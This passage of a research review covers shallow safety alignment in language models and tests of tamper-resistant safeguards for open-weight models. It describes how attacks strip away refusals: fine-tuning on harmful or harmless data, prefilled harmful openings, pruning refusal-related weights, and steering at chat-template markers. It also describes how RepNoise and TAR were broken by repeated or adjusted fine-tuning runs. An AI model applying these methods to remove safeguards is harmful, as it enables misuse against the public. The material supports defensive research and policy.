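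These figures are some of the best evidence for the diagnosis, since the attacks mostly failed once they could no longer change the opening much. With a weak constraint on every token, the attack using harmful examples still had an 86.2% success rate on Llama-2. A strong constraint on every token stopped the attack but also interfered with ordinary training. The model still learned to write database queries fairly well, but its accuracy on school maths problems fell from 25.5% before training on them to 2.1% afterward. With the constraint concentrated on the first five tokens, Llama-2 solved 37.4% of the maths problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Gemma lost no accuracy.

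The method needs a learning rate that rises gradually at the start. Because the weight begins at 1, large early steps can break the alignment before the constraint takes effect. Without the gradual rise, the harmful examples succeeded 29.1% of the time on Llama-2 and the obedience examples 69.6%.

A provider can use the constrained loss in its fine-tuning API, but someone who holds the weights can train with the ordinary loss instead. The experiments covered only two small models, released in 2023 and 2024. The team expected attackers to adapt, and *No, of Course I Can!* (2025) reports fine-tuning attacks that got past defences confined to the first few tokens.

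In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) extend the protection to the whole answer. They identify tokens that alignment makes more likely, such as "cannot", and keep their probabilities near the aligned model's at every position. When they fine-tuned four newer models this way on data that was up to 10% harmful, attack success was 5.75% to 9.27% on one set of requests and 13.50% to 29.50% on another. But refusals don't depend on these tokens alone. When the team blocked 50 of them in Qwen2.5 7B, attack success rose only from 33.5% to 41.5%.

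### Weights and chat templates

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that safety may have other kinds of depth, such as how well it survives changes to a model. Qi had already co-authored a study of where refusals lie in the weights, *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). It looked for weights in Llama-2's chat models that matter for refusing but little for other abilities. Removing such weights, less than 3% of the total, raised attack success from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tasks stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Removing about 2.5% of the ranks, which are independent components of each weight matrix, had a similar effect.

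Freezing the few weights that refusals appear to depend on did little to preserve refusals during fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, the model failed to refuse 94% of harmful requests with no weights frozen, and 89% with two-thirds of all its weights frozen. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism. The constrained loss may have done better because it limits the model's predictions regardless of which weights produce them, although the two studies used different attacks and measures.

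Another possibility is that the decision to refuse comes just before the first token. Programs place fixed formatting, called a chat template, around a user's message, including markers between the message and the answer. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* that six aligned models paid more attention to these markers when a request was harmful. Changing the models' internal states at the markers made them comply, even though the request was unchanged.

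This helps explain shallow alignment, because a model that checks the request at the markers may not check it again later. When the team added a check that continued through the answer, one jailbreak's success rate on Gemma 2 9B fell from 94.3% to 11.9%.

*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) reports that several existing defences against harmful fine-tuning fail, or damage the skill the customer wanted, when the attacker trains with one template and the defender uses another.

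### Longer openings and reasoning models

Training on recovery examples extends alignment to a certain depth, and an attacker can supply a longer opening. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested openings of up to thousands of tokens. With a 500-token opening, a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark, while the original model refused almost none. After 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate with a 100-token opening fell from 90% to 10%.

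Qi's team found that recovery training held up well under harmless fine-tuning, but they tested the fine-tuned models with plain requests. Refusals at the start of an answer may therefore survive fine-tuning that removes refusals later in the answer.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time when its answer began with 100 tokens of harmful text. Zhang and colleagues raised the refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens, without changing the model's weights. Their method pauses the answer at intervals, inserts the chat template's marker for the start of an assistant's turn, and lets the model write a few more words. If those words are a refusal, the system stops the answer.

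A second version uses a simple classifier to read the model's internal state at the marker. It caught nearly all harmful answers from the open-weight models, at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, and rarely stopped harmless ones. This suggests that models can still recognise harmful content after they have begun writing it. Both versions may let some harmful text through before they stop an answer, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch them off.

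The newest models complicate the original idea because many of them reason in writing about a request before they answer it. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found three reasoning models the safest, including both of OpenAI's gpt-oss models. But it also warns against services that let users set an answer's opening. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a harmful opening of 25 tokens cut refusals from almost 100% to below 10%, and gpt-oss was among the models affected.

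Bach and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen3 8B, which can also reason. When they supplied a harmful opening, 96.1% of its answers were harmful. Of the 384 answers, 145 contained explicit reasoning about safety, but 136 of those were still harmful, usually because the reasoning came after the harmful content. After they trained the model with their method, 231 answers contained such reasoning, and 196 of those were safe.

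Reasoning therefore seems to help more with ordinary requests than when an attacker controls the opening. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes the alignment of current models as shallow. Its method trains a model to assess the request and commit to a decision before replying, which spreads the effect of safety training across the assessment. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the strongest closed models already have deeper alignment of this kind, because Qi's token-by-token comparison requires access to the unaligned version of the same model.

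## Testing safeguards meant to survive the release of a model's weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model outside the provider's servers, where the provider's moderation filters, usage logs and account bans don't apply. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which an attacker can change. Qi, Boyi Wei and colleagues tested such protections in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (December 2024, then ICLR 2025), on which Qi and Wei are equal first authors. They call a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with much more difficulty. They re-tested two defences that other teams had designed to be durable.

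### Two defences built into the weights

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, started from evidence that safety training suppresses harmful abilities but leaves them in the model, where fine-tuning can easily bring them back. Their defence, RepNoise, tries to remove the underlying information. Each layer of a model turns the text it processes into a list of numbers called a representation. RepNoise trains the model to minimise

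L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful.

L_harmless is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which keeps the model useful. L_noise measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, and the minus sign means training makes the model worse at predicting them. The constants α and β set the balance among the three terms.

The team attacked Llama-2-7b-chat by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmful questions and answers, and a classifier scored its replies from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the attack. With the RepNoise defence, the score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. The team acknowledged that more aggressive training could still defeat it.

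Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, mainly wanted to keep a model from giving out knowledge useful for weapons. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), first pushes representations of the dangerous material towards random vectors, much as RepNoise does. It then rehearses attacks. The developer simulates fine-tuning on the dangerous material, measures how much the model has recovered, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will recover less. This training minimises

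λ₁ E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ₂ L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many attacks. L_TR is low when the safeguard still works after the attack, and L_retain is low when the model keeps its other abilities.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the team trained the model to raise the attacker's loss, the loss jumped in the first few steps of an attack and then fell quickly. Training the model to keep its predictions close to random guessing worked better, and eventually blocked the simulated attacks for all 64 steps.

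The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. Without a defence, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on the biology questions. In the revised paper, the TAR model averaged 35.2% after 26 fine-tuning attacks, while models with four other defences averaged 61% to 66%.

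### The same attacks, repeated

Qi and colleagues mostly limited their tests to attacks that the two teams said their defences could withstand. To test RepNoise, they used the original team's model, code, data and scoring. The original test had presented the training examples in a fixed order, so it gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack with five random seeds.

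The published results fell within the range of the new runs, and the team reproduced them by turning off the shuffling. But at two of the three training strengths, the defended model was almost as harmful after the worst of the five runs as an attacked model with no defence. The attacks succeeded more consistently when the team replaced the original training code with a widely used program.

They also repeated three of the published attacks on TAR, five times each. According to the original paper, two of these had failed completely and the third had raised the biology score to about 45%. The new runs again gave a range of scores that included the published figures, but the best run of each attack raised the score from about 25% to over 60%, close to the undefended model's. Small changes to the attack then made it succeed more reliably.

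An attacker who has the weights can try again after a failure, so the best run matters more than the typical one. If an attack works one time in five, ten independent attempts have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one success.

The team also doubted that either defence had removed the information it targeted. If a model has lost knowledge, training it on unrelated data should not bring that knowledge back. But training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The TAR model recovered much of its biology score after training on data that its developers had chosen as safe to keep. The score of TAR's first version rose from chance to over 45% without further training when the team put the test questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and read the full answers.

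A low score on WMDP doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. TAR's resistance seemed to come partly from unstable training. The first steps of some attacks changed the weights so much that they broke the model, which could look like successful unlearning.

### Side effects

TAR's developers had checked this version's general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Qi and colleagues added tests that require written answers and found much more damage. They also checked whether the model still refused harmful requests outside biology.

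| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR, first version | TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

The mathematics score collapsed because the model often wrote nonsense. It did the same when the team asked it 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?" The team measured this with perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to another language model. The answers' perplexity rose from 3.8 for the original model to 16.4 for TAR's second version.

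The last two rows show that a safeguard against one danger can increase another. The team suspects that TAR's training made the model lose some of its earlier refusals, as ordinary fine-tuning had done in the 2023 study.

### What a safety rating can promise

The paper compares durable safeguards to burglary ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can ever open it. Qi and colleagues want developers of model defences to be equally precise and state which changes to the weights a defence can withstand. Testers should then look for the strongest attack within those limits.

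TAR's developers first reported their results as an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same dataset with different training settings. They also reported that one form of fine-tuning that needs less computation largely broke the defence, but it accounted for only two of the 28 attacks. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model's score at 25% and two raise it to 70%. The average is about 28%, which makes the defence look successful, even though an attacker can break it by using either of those two.

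The paper credits both teams with early progress and accepts that such defences, though imperfect, may make attacks harder in some cases. A safeguard that only prevents accidental damage from harmless fine-tuning would also be useful, provided its developer claims no more than that.

### How the developers responded

TAR's developers corrected two faults. One was that the data they used to preserve the model's general ability contained a lot of the material the model was supposed to forget, which explained why the chat format had revealed so much. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the second version no longer had this weakness.

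The other fault was in the software that shuffled the training data. It ignored the seeds the developers chose, so their tests reused data orders from the defence's own training. Once this was fixed, Tamirisa and colleagues also found that results varied at 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. They now average three seeds per attack and report consistent resistance to nearly all their attacks for 500 steps, though their abstract still refers to thousands of steps.

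They also note that attacks that fail to recover the dangerous knowledge usually damage the model's other abilities. They see this damage as a problem for the attacker, but it could also affect an honest user whose data happens to include some of the restricted material.

RepNoise's lead author, Domenic Rosati, has since accepted much of the criticism. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write that existing methods fail under systematic evaluation, and cite the paper by Qi and Wei's team as evidence. They re-tested TAR and RepNoise on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at five training strengths. At the weakest, the TAR model scored only 30.7% on WMDP's biology questions after 510 steps. At the other four, it passed 60% within about 66 to 126 steps, and the RepNoise model did so within 30 to 40. A model treated with ELM, another unlearning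 method, took 20 to 33 steps.

The attacker therefore needed roughly two and a half to four times as much training against TAR as against ELM. This supports the concession that safeguards can make attacks take more work, but even 126 training steps is very little work.

The same paper also explains what a defence of this kind can achieve. Training has to take smaller steps where the loss curves sharply. If L measures the sharpest curvature, θ₀ the starting weights and θ* the weights the attacker wants, the paper gives a worst-case bound on the number of steps *k*:

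*k* ≥ (L‖θ₀ − θ*‖)² / ε².

Here ε is how close to flat the loss must become before training stops. Doubling L quadruples the bound. The team's own method, SpecDef, raises L by enlarging parts of some weight matrices and adding layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. This makes the model very slow to train.

However, Rosati and colleagues also prove that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size. The result applies to a broad class of defences that work by slowing training. They therefore consider such methods useful against accidental misuse and say that stopping a determined attacker will require a different approach.

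### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that pretrained models already contain harmful knowledge, so an attacker may only need to bring it out. Many defences are instead built on the assumption that harmful fine-tuning teaches a model something new. A developer could avoid this problem by never teaching the model the harmful knowledge.

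*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on such text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models with existing defences added after pretraining, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering also seems less suited to harms that require no specialist knowledge, such as harassment. Developers also have to choose it before the most expensive stage of training.

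The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls this work the biggest leap in progress but describes the remaining barriers as "frighteningly low". It adds that a capable AI model could help an attacker engineer the removal of a safeguard. Tamper resistance would then mostly increase the effort and resources an attacker needs.

Fine-tuning is also only one way to misuse a downloaded model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test of a safeguard. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources than training requires. The paper examines three models, including one whose developers built safety into pretraining. Neither RepNoise nor TAR was designed to stop such attacks, so both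 would remain open to them even if they resisted fine-tuning perfectly.

### Whether to release the weights

The main argument for caution is that open models cannot be "unreleased", as Tamirisa and colleagues write, so a safeguard that someone breaks later stays broken in every copy. Qi and colleagues add that open models are approaching the best closed ones in ability. If attackers can do as much harm with an open model as with a closed one, better protection for closed models won't reduce the overall risk of misuse.

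The same paper also calls open-weight models critical to developing safe and beneficial AI, because academics and the public can experiment with them. It notes that closed weights are not entirely secure either, since thieves may steal and publish them. Rosati and colleagues warned that fine-tuning APIs also expose closed models to harmful fine-tuning, as Qi's team had told policymakers, although a provider can still respond to an attack.

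Supporters of open release also ask about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. OpenAI used a similar comparison before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers assumed that attackers would fine-tune the model and tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The resulting model performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both areas. Its biological capabilities were at most slightly greater than those of other open models. OpenAI said these findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

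This kind of test avoids the problem that Qi and Wei's team exposed, because it doesn't depend on any safeguard surviving. But the testers need to be about as good as future attackers, who will have better methods and unlimited time. Comparisons with existing open models can also become more permissive over time, since each release raises the baseline for the next. Few developers publish such tests. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no public sign that leading open-weight developers thoroughly evaluate their models with the safeguards removed, and noted that Meta generally gives no figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models.

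Governments began to address open-weight models while this research was still new. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the risks of open-weight models but not to restrict the models yet. Qi and colleagues cite draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as an early sign that policymakers saw durable safeguards as a way to manage those risks. They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers liable for some failures to prevent misuse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The EU's AI Act, adopted that year, exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk".

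Regulators who rely on a safeguard that works only in its developer's own tests may approve a release they would otherwise have questioned. The paper's ten authors also expect that governments may heavily regulate or even ban open-weight models if the models keep becoming more capable and nobody can build meaningful safeguards for them. They would consider this a loss for researchers and the public.
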